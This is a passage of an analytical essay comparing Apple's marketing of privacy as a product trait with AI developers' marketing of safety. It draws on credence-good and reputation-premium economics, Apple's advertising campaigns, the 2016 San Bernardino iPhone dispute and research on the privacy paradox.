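# Apple's privacy branding as an analogue for safety branding in AI

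## What does it mean to sell privacy or safety as a product trait?

Privacy branding presents the protection of customers' personal data as a reason to buy a product. Apple is the best-known example. Safety branding is a newer practice in which an AI developer presents itself as building and releasing models more carefully than its rivals, and uses that reputation to sell its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main example among the companies that train the most capable models. Both companies ask buyers to pay for a quality they cannot inspect before purchase and often cannot judge afterwards.

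Apple earns most of its money from devices and the services that run on them. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Services, such as app-store commissions and subscriptions, brought in $123.3 billion, roughly a quarter of the total, according to GadgetBond's *Apple Services reaches new all-time revenue high* (2026). The iPhone alone supplied 50.3% of revenue in the final quarter, according to Voorhees's *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* (2026). The typical Apple customer therefore pays Apple directly for a device, and privacy can be one of the reasons to buy it. But record revenue doesn't show how much privacy matters to buyers.

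Anthropic sells access to its models to businesses and individuals. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the company as "an AI safety and research company" that wants to start a "race to the top", in which AI developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. It also says that building trustworthy systems is a collective responsibility "and the market agrees". Anthropic is making a commercial claim that customers reward safety, but it gives no figures for this there. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz has compared Anthropic to Apple, and Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by the analyst Ben Thompson, calls Apple probably the closest analogy.

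### What the two words cover

Privacy as a product trait includes at least three things, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. Data collection covers what the company itself gathers and keeps about its customers. Tracking links one person's activity across apps and websites that belong to different companies, usually to target advertising at them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, which protects the customer against thieves and, depending on who holds the key, against the company and the police. A company might encrypt every message and still keep a detailed log of what each customer downloads, or stop other companies from tracking while it collects a good deal of data itself.

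AI safety is a broader term than privacy, and people use it more loosely. Its most everyday meaning is reliability: the model gives correct answers, does not invent sources and carries out the task its user set. It also means resistance to misuse, so that the model does not help with a cyberattack even when a user tries to talk it round its restrictions (a "jailbreak"). It can also mean that a model working by itself pursues the goals its developers and users intended, rather than deceiving them or taking actions nobody asked for. In its broadest sense, the term covers catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI harms a whole society or humanity. Anthropic draws on most of these meanings when it describes itself. The company promises systems that are reliable, interpretable (people can understand how the model reaches its outputs) and steerable (people can direct it), and warns that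 AI could pose "unprecedented risks to humanity".

The breadth of "safety" makes it easy to misjudge whether safety sells. A bank that picks a model because it makes fewer mistakes is buying reliability, which is hard to tell apart from general quality. The purchase is little evidence that the bank would pay extra to lower the odds of a catastrophe. Privacy poses a similar problem, since a customer who wants encrypted messages may not mind targeted advertising. The problem is smaller, though, because data collection, tracking and encryption mostly concern the customer's own data, whereas the parts of AI safety protect different people, with reliability protecting the customer and resistance to misuse mostly protecting strangers.

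### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort product traits by when the buyer can learn about them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restated a distinction Nelson first made in 1970 between search qualities, which the buyer can check before paying, and experience qualities, which show only in use. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using the product. A credence good is one whose important qualities are of this kind.

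How far a buyer can trust a seller's word depends on the type of good. A shop that misdescribes a dress loses the sale once the customer sees it, while a lie about the taste of tuna works once per customer. Nelson argued that the threat of losing repeat purchases makes some advertising believable, chiefly claims about what a product is for. For example, it seldom pays to lure people with upset stomachs into buying a cure for athlete's foot. The threat doesn't make rankings believable, because the maker of the least soothing stomach remedy has every reason to advertise it as the most soothing. "The most private phone" and "the safest AI lab" are also rankings, and for a credence good the threat deters false claims even less, since a deceived customer may have had exactly the same experience as a well-served one.

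Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that "credence good" has two meanings in the literature. In one, the customer does not know what she needs and depends on an expert who both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure. In the other, she knows what she wants but finds it too difficult or expensive to judge whether she got it. Much of the evidence on cheating comes from expert services such as medicine and car repair. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives, and an experiment in Athens, where taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way. In Chiu and Karni's own model of such markets, every outcome involves some fraud. But the model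 assumes that reputation plays no role, so it is a poor guide to a company with a famous name.

Privacy and safety are credence goods in the sense that buyers know what they want but can't readily check whether they got it. An iPhone buyer, for example, knows what it would mean for Apple to leave her data alone, but she has no practical way of finding out whether it does.

Few products are purely credence goods. A phone's screen size is a search quality and its battery life is an experience quality, but buyers have to take its handling of data on trust. AI models are similarly mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, finds the day-to-day safety and reliability of consumer products fairly transparent, because benchmarks for hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts) are widely available and reviewers document how well the models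 write code. It treats rare, severe events as a separate question. On that division, everyday reliability is an experience quality, while buyers learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from using a model. Catastrophic risk may be even harder to judge than an ordinary credence quality, because a careless lab can go for years without a disaster and a careful one can be unlucky, so a clean record is weak evidence even for an expert who has seen all of it.

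### How hidden quality can drive out good products

If buyers cannot see quality, sellers who provide it may not survive. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed this with used cars. Sellers know which of their cars are good and which are bad ("lemons"), while buyers know only the average quality. Suppose, scaling up his numbers, that cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of $2,000, all the owners offer their cars, and the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so no one buys. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw. The average remaining car is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer, so again no one buys. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that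 price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

Whether the market collapses completely depends on the particular numbers, but the mechanism is general. When buyers judge by average quality, a seller who improves quality raises the average slightly and gets only a small share of the reward, while competitors get the rest. Akerlof counted the loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

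Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar applied the lemons argument to online privacy in 2004, as *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) recounts. They argued that visitors to a website can hardly determine how much information it captures or what happens to it afterwards. According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), practically every privacy policy opens by saying that privacy is a top priority, and many then admit further down that third parties may track the visitor. The policy of a site that allows no tracking therefore looks much like the others at first glance. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg concluded that people will not pay for a quality they cannot recognise and that "the market spirals downward". Both 2025 texts describe an earlier web, in which only a few firms, including some search engines, used privacy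 as a selling point. The lemons argument alone cannot explain why Apple chose to advertise privacy to a mass market.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI. The study simulates a market of good AI systems and lemons, and varies how much participants learn about each system before they decide whether to use it. Some of the lemons score high on accuracy in outside tests, which makes them harder to spot. Partial disclosure, even a simple badge, can still reduce harmful adoption, provided that the low-accuracy labels reliably identify lemons. Accuracy is probably the easiest part of AI safety to label. Labels for resistance to misuse would be harder to get right, and labels for catastrophic risk harder still.

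### What keeps a seller honest

The car owners in Akerlof's model have no brand names to protect. A company that expects to sell under one name for decades stands to lose something if customers catch it cheating, and Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that loss is large enough to keep it honest. They assumed that no court enforces the promise of quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Under those conditions, an ordinary competitive price can't assure quality. If the price only just covers the cost of good quality, an honest seller makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by giving them up and cheating always pays. Buyers who want good quality therefore have to pay a quality premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". The premium is a margin above the cost of honest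 supply, and the seller keeps earning it for as long as it keeps its good name.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price of quality from the same reasoning, and the algebra for delayed detection is already in an earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). Take a company that sells one unit a year. Let π be the premium, c the amount that cheating saves on each unit, r the yearly interest rate and T the number of years before buyers find out. An honest seller earns π every year for ever. A cheat earns π + c a year for T years and nothing after that. During the first T years the cheat is ahead by c a year, which is worth today

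c × ((1 + r)/r) × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^T).

From then on the honest seller is ahead by π a year for ever, which is worth today

π × ((1 + r)/r) × 1/(1 + r)^T.

Honesty pays when the honest seller's later advantage is worth at least as much as the cheat's early one. Cancelling (1 + r)/r and multiplying through by (1 + r)^T gives

π ≥ c × ((1 + r)^T − 1).

Suppose that cheating saves $50 per unit and that the interest rate is 10%.

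| Years before buyers find out | Smallest premium that keeps the seller honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | $5 |
| 5 | about $31 |
| 10 | about $80 |
| 20 | about $286 |
| Never | no premium is enough |

A seller who cheats gains now and suffers the punishment later. Because interest lowers the present value of a later punishment, the premium needed to deter cheating grows faster than the delay. When detection takes ten years, buyers have to pay $80 extra to stop a seller from saving $50 by cheating. Many would rather buy the cheap version and accept its lower quality. Klein and Leffler allow for this outcome, in which some price would guarantee quality but nobody makes the good product because the guarantee costs more than it is worth to buyers.

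Buyers may also notice a product's true quality only by chance. Shapiro covered this case too, and gave safety features as an example of a trait that is hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers have a probability d of noticing the true quality in any year, the required premium becomes r × c / d. With the same $50 and 10%, the premium must be $50 if the chance is one in ten each year, and $500 if it is one in a hundred.

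What a seller gains by cheating, c, depends on the product. A tuna canner who cheats spends less on fish. A company that cheats on privacy gains the income it could earn from its customers' data, which is large for an advertising company and probably smaller for a phone maker. An AI lab that cheats on safety saves time as well as the cost of tests and safeguards. If several labs are racing to release similar models, a few months' lead may be worth much more than the testing budget, so c could be very large.

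Other circumstances also change the premium. A legal minimum standard lowers it, because a seller who cheats saves less when quality cannot fall below the standard. Slow word of mouth raises it, as does a steady inflow of new customers who have not heard about the cheating. Expected growth lowers it, because a growing firm has more future sales to lose, and this favours AI labs whose customers expect them to expand. The arrangement fails if buyers know when the seller will leave the market. A seller who will leave after next year has no reason to be honest next year. Buyers who foresee this will not pay the premium then, which removes the reason for honesty this year, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

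Sellers could offer guarantees instead, but Shapiro thought these imperfect. A washing machine, for example, may carry a one-year guarantee when the buyer expects it to last ten years. Guarantees of privacy and safety are weaker still, because customers can't make a claim for a failure they can't detect.

In these models, competitors cannot undercut the premium because buyers distrust a price too low to keep the seller honest. New firms have to sell at the price of the lowest quality until they have proved themselves. In Shapiro's model the later premium exactly repays them for that, so it is not excess profit. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms compete by investing in brand capital, such as logos, lavish shops and advertising, which loses its value if the firm cheats and damages its name. An expensive campaign therefore carries some information even when its message is empty, because it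 shows that the firm has put money at risk. This applies to a billboard about privacy only if customers would leave when the firm was caught breaking its promise.

Klein and Leffler's basic model assumes that every buyer learns of a firm's cheating by the next period and never comes back. Real customers are less informed and more forgiving. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that reputation can still partly reward quality when customers judge it imperfectly after use. High-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But if buyers can never tell good quality from bad, bad quality produces no extra dissatisfied customers, and Rogerson's mechanism doesn't work.

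### Four tests for the comparison

The models suggest four tests of whether Apple's experience with privacy carries over to AI safety. The first is whether buyers care about the trait enough to pay more for it or switch suppliers over it. If they don't, the seller has no premium to lose by breaking its promise, and only conscience or the law would make it keep that promise. Buyers' actual choices are better evidence of how much they care than what they tell pollsters. For AI, the evidence also has to show which part of safety buyers value, because demand for reliable answers could be mistaken for demand for safety in general.

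Outsiders have to be able to check the claim, but individual buyers don't, because a single researcher, journalist or regulator who exposes a cheat can inform everyone else. In practice, T is the time the quickest competent outsider needs to catch the cheating, plus the time the news takes to spread. A credence good can therefore support an honest brand as long as somebody can test it. Whether anybody can test the claim has to be settled separately for tracking, encryption, misuse and so on, and the answers may well differ as much within each brand as between the two.

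A product's privacy or safety can affect people who didn't buy it. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a seller for harm they suffer themselves, but much of the harm from unsafe AI would be an externality, falling on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Anthropic defines its "users" broadly, to include anyone its technology affects, but most of those people have no subscription to cancel. A privacy rule can also cost outsiders money, as when it protects a phone's owner at the expense of the companies that advertise to her. Catastrophic risk raises another problem, because sellers in the model are deterred from cheating by the threat of lost sales, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no future sales to lose.

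The remaining test is whether the seller can constrain its rivals. Apple can set rules for other companies' apps because it owns the platform they run on. In Shapiro's version of the reputation model, raising the minimum standard inflicts a capital loss on firms with good reputations, because it narrows the gap between their quality and the worst that a rival may sell. A company that sells itself on quality and still pushes for rules on everyone must therefore have some other motive. It may want to weaken its competitors, protect the industry's reputation, or prevent the harm itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that customers often see an industry's reputation more clearly than the quality of one product, which lets careless firms benefit from the care that others take. Any of these motives could lead to the same proposed rule, so the rule's effects on rivals and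 on the people it protects are better evidence than the company's stated reasons.

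## How did Apple turn privacy into something it could advertise?

Apple's chief executives talked about privacy for years before the company ran commercials about it. In 2010 Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, took questions at the D8 technology conference, with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg present, according to *Steve Jobs Talked About the Importance of Privacy* (Reisinger, 2018). Jobs said privacy means that people "know what they're signing up for, in plain English ...". Quartz's *Steve Jobs tried to warn Mark Zuckerberg about privacy in 2010* reports that he also advised asking users every time and letting them say when they were tired of being asked. Apple already worked this way with location data. Its phones showed a pop-up about location tracking rather than leaving app developers to decide whether to warn users, according to Slashdot's *Steve Jobs Tried To Warn Mark Zuckerberg About Privacy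 In 2010*. Digital Trends (2016) recalled that Jobs illustrated the danger with the example of a teenager stalked through a phone's location data.

Jobs defined privacy as consent, which allows a company to collect a great deal of data if it asks first. This is a weaker promise than collecting little, but it has a commercial advantage because users can see a request for permission but not the data a company has decided not to gather.

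### Cook's open letter

Tim Cook, who succeeded Jobs in 2011, published an open letter on privacy in September 2014. He needed to repair Apple's reputation because hackers had just stolen intimate photographs of dozens of celebrities from iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Rayman (2014) reported that Apple used the launch of iOS 8, its new iPhone software, to defend its record and introduce new security measures.

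iClarified's *Apple Posts 'A Message From Tim Cook'* (2014) reprints the letter. Its central argument is about money. "When an online service is free, you're not the customer," Cook wrote. "You're the product." Apple sold products, so it built no profile of its customers' emails or browsing to sell to advertisers, and it made no money from what they stored on an iPhone or in iCloud. Cook admitted one exception, a small advertising network called iAd, and listed services whose data it did not receive, among them Health, Maps, Siri and iMessage. He ended with a pledge that Apple had never worked with any government to create a back door, meaning a deliberate way round its security, and never would.

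Cook was asking readers to judge Apple's incentives, which are fairly public, because they could not judge its software. In terms of the reputation models, he was arguing that Apple had little to gain by cheating. He named no rival, and Fortune (2014) observed that he didn't have to, because the interviewer Charlie Rose had already named Google. In Daring Fireball's *Tim Cook on Apple and Privacy* (2014), the blogger John Gruber thought that Apple's leaders took privacy seriously both on moral grounds and as an advantage over Google.

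### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and injured 22. Both attackers died in a shoot-out the same day. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that Farook's employer, the county health department, had issued to him. Agents had a search warrant and the employer's consent but didn't have the passcode.

*Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), filed by the U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California, describes what stopped the FBI from guessing the passcode to Farook's iPhone. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer could normally try them all. But the iPhone's software imposed delays between wrong guesses, and if Farook had turned on an optional setting, ten wrong guesses would destroy the encryption key and leave the data permanently unreadable.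 The FBI had iCloud backups of the phone, but the latest was from October 19, about six weeks before the attack.

On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple had to produce a special version of the iPhone's software, for this phone alone, that would remove the delays and the automatic erasure and let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically. Only Apple could supply the software, because iPhones don't run code without Apple's digital signature.

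Cook publicly refused the same day. In Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), he wrote that the company had given the FBI the data it held and its engineers' advice, but considered this software too dangerous to create. He compared it to "a master key, capable of opening hundreds of millions of locks".

Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California, 2016) called this a light burden for a company with 100,000 staff, and rejected the comparison with a master key. It argued that the software would contain the unique identifier of Farook's phone, and that altering it to fit another phone would invalidate Apple's signature and prevent it from running. Apple (2016) answered that it writes one operating system for each model and adds the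 identifier only at installation, so once the tool existed, Apple could adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes.

Both descriptions can be true. A thief who stole the software could not simply have loaded it on a second phone, but Apple could have prepared a copy for another phone, and a court could have ordered it to. The FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress he would "of course" go back to the courts in later cases. So Apple had good reason to expect repeated orders, even if calling the software a master key was an exaggeration.

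The case ended before Judge Pym ruled on Apple's objections. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone* reports that on March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an "outside party" might be able to unlock the phone. A week later, the government told the court that it had the data. The FBI had opened the phone without Apple writing the software. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) then cancelled the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot.

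### Was Apple protecting its brand?

In its February motion, the Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Apple's refusal appeared to rest on "its concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". In March they blamed the difficulty on a "deliberate marketing decision" to build phones that the government could not search. The Los Angeles Times (2016) described the February filing as aimed at public opinion as much as at the judge. Apple also addressed the public, and MacRumors' *Apple Says Opposing FBI is 'Absolutely Not' a 'Marketing Strategy'* (2016) reported that it denied the charge outright on a question-and-answer page.

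Apple replied more fully in its March brief. Robert Ferrini, a senior advertising executive, declared that Apple had placed about 1,793 advertisements worldwide since it introduced the encryption in 2014, 627 of them in the United States, and that none had promoted the software's ability to block law enforcement requests. Apple also quoted Comey, who had told Congress that he did not question the company's motive, and a New York judge who had declined to treat its objection in a similar case as mere public relations.

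Ferrini's count was narrower than the government's accusation. He counted print, television, online, cinema and radio advertisements and billboards, but a company also sells through its own website. In September 2014 Apple had written there, "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode." It added that it could not feasibly respond to warrants for data on phones running iOS 8. The Justice Department quoted this passage in a footnote, and it is better evidence than the rhetoric in the main text because Apple was comparing itself with its competitors on exactly this point. Elmer-DeWitt (2016), in *About Those 1,793 Apple Ads That Don't Mention Encryption*, called the government's accusation a low blow with some truth in it.

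The accusation is less convincing as a reason to doubt Apple's sincerity, since a company can object on principle and also know that the objection suits its brand. In the reputation models, fear of damaging the brand is what keeps a seller honest. If Apple resisted because customers would otherwise stop trusting it, those customers had more reason to rely on its promise than if the promise depended on Cook's conscience. Whether damage to a brand should excuse a company from a court order is a separate question, and the government cited telephone companies that had made a similar argument and lost.

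Elmer-DeWitt applied Ben Thompson's term "strategy credit" to Apple, meaning an uncomplicated decision that makes a company look good beside rivals who face harder trade-offs. The term fits Apple's promise not to sell profiles, since Apple had little advertising income to give up. It fits the court fight less well, because refusing the FBI carried risk. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, sided with the FBI, as did some of the victims. A critic writing for Lawfare objected that Apple was taking a decision about public safety away from elected representatives. Google, Facebook and Twitter supported Apple, and Cook told employees that most of the thousands of messages he had received were favourable. None of this shows whether the dispute gained or lost Apple any sales.

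The dispute gave Apple an unusual kind of endorsement. For almost five weeks the Justice Department insisted that it could not get into an iPhone without Apple's help, a claim more persuasive from an opponent than from the manufacturer. The FBI then got in without that help, which made the episode poor evidence that nobody but Apple could break into its phones. It was still good evidence that Apple would resist an order to weaken them.

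Apple's advertising later moved closer to what Ferrini had denied. On the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy, the law professor Daniel Solove describes a 2025 Apple commercial in which an interrogator takes a man's phone out of an evidence bag and boasts that he will learn everything from it, then despairs when he sees that it is an iPhone. The commercial doesn't establish Apple's motives in 2016, but by 2025 the company evidently thought that a phone that defeats an interrogator would appeal to buyers.

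### From a speech to a slogan

In October 2018 Cook spoke to privacy commissioners in Brussels and quoted Jobs's 2010 definition of privacy almost word for word (9to5Mac, *Steve Jobs nailed the tech privacy issue back in 2010*, 2018). He had also begun to attack a "data-industrial complex" that had "weaponized" personal data (Kelleher, *New Apple TV Ad on Privacy Hits Facebook and Google*, 2019). In January 2019 he called for a federal privacy law in an article for *Time*.

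That same month, Apple hung a billboard in Las Vegas during CES, the consumer electronics trade fair. It read "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone", a play on the city's slogan. Marketing-Interactive's *Apple's new campaign proves the internet really won't leave you alone* dates the "Privacy. That's iPhone" campaign from this billboard. Within three months, Apple had turned an argument it was making to regulators into a joke that passers-by could understand without knowing anything about encryption.

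### How the commercials make privacy visible

Privacy is hard to film because nothing visible happens when it works. The first "Privacy. That's iPhone" commercial, which began airing on American television in March 2019, avoided this problem by not showing data at all. The 45-second ad shows a few dozen familiar moments, including doors slamming, windows being locked, diners lowering their voices, and a man in a public toilet looking for the most private urinal. It closes with the line "If privacy matters in your life, it should matter to the phone your life ..."

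The images show that viewers already want privacy, which few would deny, but not what an iPhone does to protect it. They don't show any competitors either, although Kelleher readily named Google, Facebook and Amazon as the targets. Viewers have to trust that Apple provides the privacy the images make them want, and the only thing the commercial gives them to do is buy a phone.

RetailWire's *Will Apple's privacy positioning remake digital marketing?* (2022) describes Apple's ad "Data Auction", released in May 2022, in which a young woman named Ellie stumbles into a secret Sotheby's-style sale where data brokers are bidding for her personal information. Her emails go first, and the auctioneer calls them "wonderfully personal". Her drugstore purchases and location follow, then her contacts (including her grandmother), recent transactions, browsing history and late-night texting habits. "It's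 not creepy!" the auctioneer declares. "It's commerce!" Ellie takes out her iPhone and turns on App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which makes apps ask before they track a user across other companies' apps and sites, and then Mail Privacy Protection, which obstructs trackers hidden in emails. The bidders vanish, and eventually the auctioneer does too.

The auction represents automated data trading as a scene with a room, bidders and prices. It also presents the data as Ellie's property, so selling it looks like theft. The villain is an industry, and viewers can imagine whichever company they like among the bidders. Christine Russo, a retail consultant, told RetailWire she wished the bidders had looked more like the data miners at Facebook and Snap.

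At the end, everyone in the room disappears, which implies more protection than the two features can provide. Neither deletes what brokers already hold, and no setting on Ellie's phone would stop a drugstore from selling a record of something she bought with cash and a loyalty card. The closing words, "It's your data. iPhone helps keep it that way," are much more careful than the pictures.

Apple again used physical discomfort in its June 2026 campaign for Safari, its browser. The main film, "Clingers", presents online trackers as people in chrome-coloured tracksuits who hang on strangers' backs and peer at their phones. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Highlights Safari Privacy Features in New iPhone Ad* that the trackers multiply as the strangers browse. MacRumors' *Apple's New Ad Pitches Safari as a More Private Alternative to Chrome* (2026) adds that some sit on people's shoulders for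 a better view. When the strangers open Safari, the trackers burst into silver glitter. In a companion campaign, the same characters appear inside online advertising spaces and seem to watch the reader.

The suits are a pun on Chrome, Google's browser, and one character even points them out (AppleInsider, 2026). Apple had made a similar joke in its 2024 ad "Flock", in which bird-like security cameras pester people until someone opens Safari and the cameras explode (MacRumors, *Apple Launches New Safari Ad Campaign*, 2024). The Nightly's *Apple warns iPhone users* interpreted the ad's title as a jab at FLoC, Google's early name for a plan to do without tracking cookies. By October 2026 Apple was naming Chrome directly, telling Mac users on its "Switch to Safari" page that "Safari is a more powerful and private browser than Chrome". A hint is probably safer than a named comparison, because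 a competitor that responds to a hint has to admit that the description fits.

App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which came into force in April 2021, let Apple end its commercials by showing a user stop the tracking. A 2020 commercial, in which people announce their private messages and browsing to strangers, ends with only a slogan. In the 2021 commercial, a crowd follows a man around and looks over his shoulder until he chooses not to allow tracking, and then they all vanish. "Data Auction" also shows a threat that one tap removes, and in the Safari films the user taps the browser's icon. Because Safari's tracking protections are on by default, the user only has to choose Apple's browser over Google's.

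### Why a permission prompt also works as an advertisement

The man in the 2021 commercial presses a button that real iPhone owners also see. It is part of the ATT prompt, which appears when an app, often from a company that depends on advertising revenue, wants permission to track its user. The prompt names the app, and Apple controls the design, including the word "track". Apple pays nothing to show the prompt, which appears when the subject matters to the user and can appear again for each new app that asks. Before it existed, most users had no occasion to notice that an app wanted to track them elsewhere. The prompt informs them of the other company's practice and presents Apple as the company that asked them about it. Cook nevertheless described Apple's part as neutral. "We're not making the decision," he told Fortune (2021), tracing the approach to Jobs's advice to ask people repeatedly.

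In the economists' terms, the prompt adds an experience quality to a credence good. The owner sees the prompt and answers it, though she can't see whether her data is kept from passing between two companies. In 2022 Apple made a commercial about the prompt, so the advertisement and the product each reminded people of the other.

An iPhone owner could still infer too much from the tracking prompt. Seeing it gives her strong evidence that she has a choice, but only weak evidence that her choice protects her, because an app that found another way to track her would look exactly the same on her screen.

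AI companies have no safety feature quite as easy to advertise as Apple's tracking prompt, which gives the customer control and inconveniences another company. The safety measure their customers notice most is probably a model's refusal to answer a request. Refusals are visible and frequent, like the prompt, but a customer who wanted an answer experiences them as a fault in the product.

### Which claims could turn out to be false?

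Apple had learned earlier that a precise claim about an invisible quality can backfire. Its website used to say of the Mac, "It doesn't get PC viruses". In 2012, malware called Flashback infected Macs and assembled a network of 550,000 of them. Apple then changed the line to "It's built to be safe", as SecurityWeek reported. The old line was arguably still accurate, since Flashback was written for Macs, but it had suggested that Macs were immune, which the outbreak disproved. The new line described what Apple had built the Mac to be, so an outbreak could not disprove it.

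The privacy campaigns contain both kinds of claim.

| Claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Apple builds no profile from emails or browsing to sell to advertisers (2014) | Internal records, a leak or a regulator's inquiry |
| Apple has never created a back door for a government and never will (2014) | A single back door, then or later |
| Apple "cannot bypass your passcode" (2014) | Proof that Apple can get past it |
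| "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone" (2019) | Any iCloud backup |
| "iPhone helps keep it that way" (2020 and 2022) | Almost nothing, since any help at all makes it true |
| Safari blocks third-party cookies by default (2026) | A test of the browser |
| Safari is more private than Chrome (October 2026) | It depends on how one measures privacy |

The San Bernardino case tested two of these claims. The Justice Department argued that Apple had contradicted its statement about passcodes by conceding that it could do what the court ordered, but this was only partly right. Apple still could not read the phone or skip the passcode, though it could remove the barriers that stopped the FBI from guessing it. "Cannot bypass" was defensible, but the statement that Apple could not feasibly respond to warrants went too far. The case also contradicted a literal reading of the Las Vegas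 billboard, three years before it appeared, because much of what happened on Farook's phone had gone to iCloud, where the FBI obtained it with a warrant.

Apple's vaguest privacy claims tend to be in its films, and its most precise ones in letters and on web pages. "Clingers" shows trackers turning to glitter, while the supporting web pages specify that Safari blocks third-party cookies by default, strips tracking parameters from web addresses in Private Browsing and hides the user's internet address from known trackers. A researcher can test all of these claims without Apple's permission. Few people who see the film will test them, but they could read about a failed test in the press. Cook's promise about advertising profiles is just as precise, but an outsider can't test it with a browser because it concerns what happens inside Apple.

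## Do buyers choose privacy, and will they pay for it?

People may say they value privacy without acting on it, and those who avoid apps that collect a lot of data may still not choose a phone for its privacy. Apple earns a quality premium from privacy only if some customers buy or keep an iPhone because of it. Most of the research is about websites and apps rather than phones, so it is better evidence of whether people care about privacy than of how much their concern is worth to Apple.

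### What people say and what they do

*How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2020) cites a 2015 survey in which 93% of American adults said it was important to control who can get information about them. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) cites a 2002 study in which 82% of online shoppers were willing to give personal data to a new shopping site for a chance to win $100. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and careless behavior the privacy paradox. The two figures come from different people thirteen years apart, so they don't prove that any individual was inconsistent, but many other studies have found the same pattern.

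Some of the gap comes from the survey questions. People can call privacy important without giving anything up, and they can sincerely think so while caring more about price. Tsai and colleagues asked people who had signed up for a shopping study how much various factors affected their choice of website, on a scale from 0 to 6. Price averaged 5.61 and the return policy 4.72. The privacy policy averaged 4.27, which was not statistically different from shipping speed, customer service or site design.

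Several other explanations are possible. People may not know what happens to their data or how to protect it, or they may know but find the trade-offs too complicated to work out. They may care less than they say. They may prefer a small reward now to avoiding a harm that might come later. These explanations predict different reactions when a seller makes privacy easy to see. If ignorance is the main cause, shoppers who can compare privacy at a glance should start to choose it, but if they hardly care, the information should not change what they buy.

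### Paying extra for batteries

Tsai and colleagues tested this with real purchases. They recruited people in Pittsburgh and left out the 12.5% of applicants who saw little or no privacy risk in online shopping. Each participant received $45 and used a personal credit card to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator through a search engine. The researchers chose the vibrator because people in an earlier survey were uneasy about buying sex toys online. Each product cost about $15, and participants kept the products and any leftover money, so choosing a cheaper seller left them with more money.

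The search engine listed the cheapest seller first, and the next few sellers offered better privacy at gradually higher prices. A third of the 48 participants saw privacy ratings, shown as up to four green boxes beside each seller. Another third saw the same boxes, described as ratings of accessibility for people with impaired vision. The rest saw no boxes.

Most participants who saw no privacy ratings bought from the cheapest seller. Among those who saw the ratings, 79% of battery purchases and 67% of vibrator purchases went to a site with a privacy rating, and at least half of these went to a site with the top rating. On average, these participants paid about 60 cents, or 4%, more for each product than the group that saw no rating boxes ($15.23 against $14.64 for the batteries, and $15.88 against $15.26 for the vibrator). Boxes that rated accessibility instead of privacy raised the average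 price by only four or five cents, which could easily have been chance, so the appeal of green boxes does not explain the higher prices.

The experiment is good evidence that ignorance explains part of the paradox. The participants had said they were concerned about privacy, and they acted on that concern once they could see which sites offered it. But the experiment shows little about how much they would pay. The best-rated sites charged only 3% to 5% more for the batteries and 7% to 10% more for the vibrator, so it didn't test whether participants would pay a much larger premium. The researchers had also removed the least concerned people. The ratings summarised what each site's privacy policy promised, and shoppers had no way to check whether the site kept those promises.

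### What happened when Apple labelled apps

Apple set up a much larger test in December 2020, when it began requiring privacy labels in its App Store. Each label lists the types of data an app collects and what the developer does with them, in a standard format modelled on nutrition labels. Developers fill in the labels themselves, so users see what companies say they collect.

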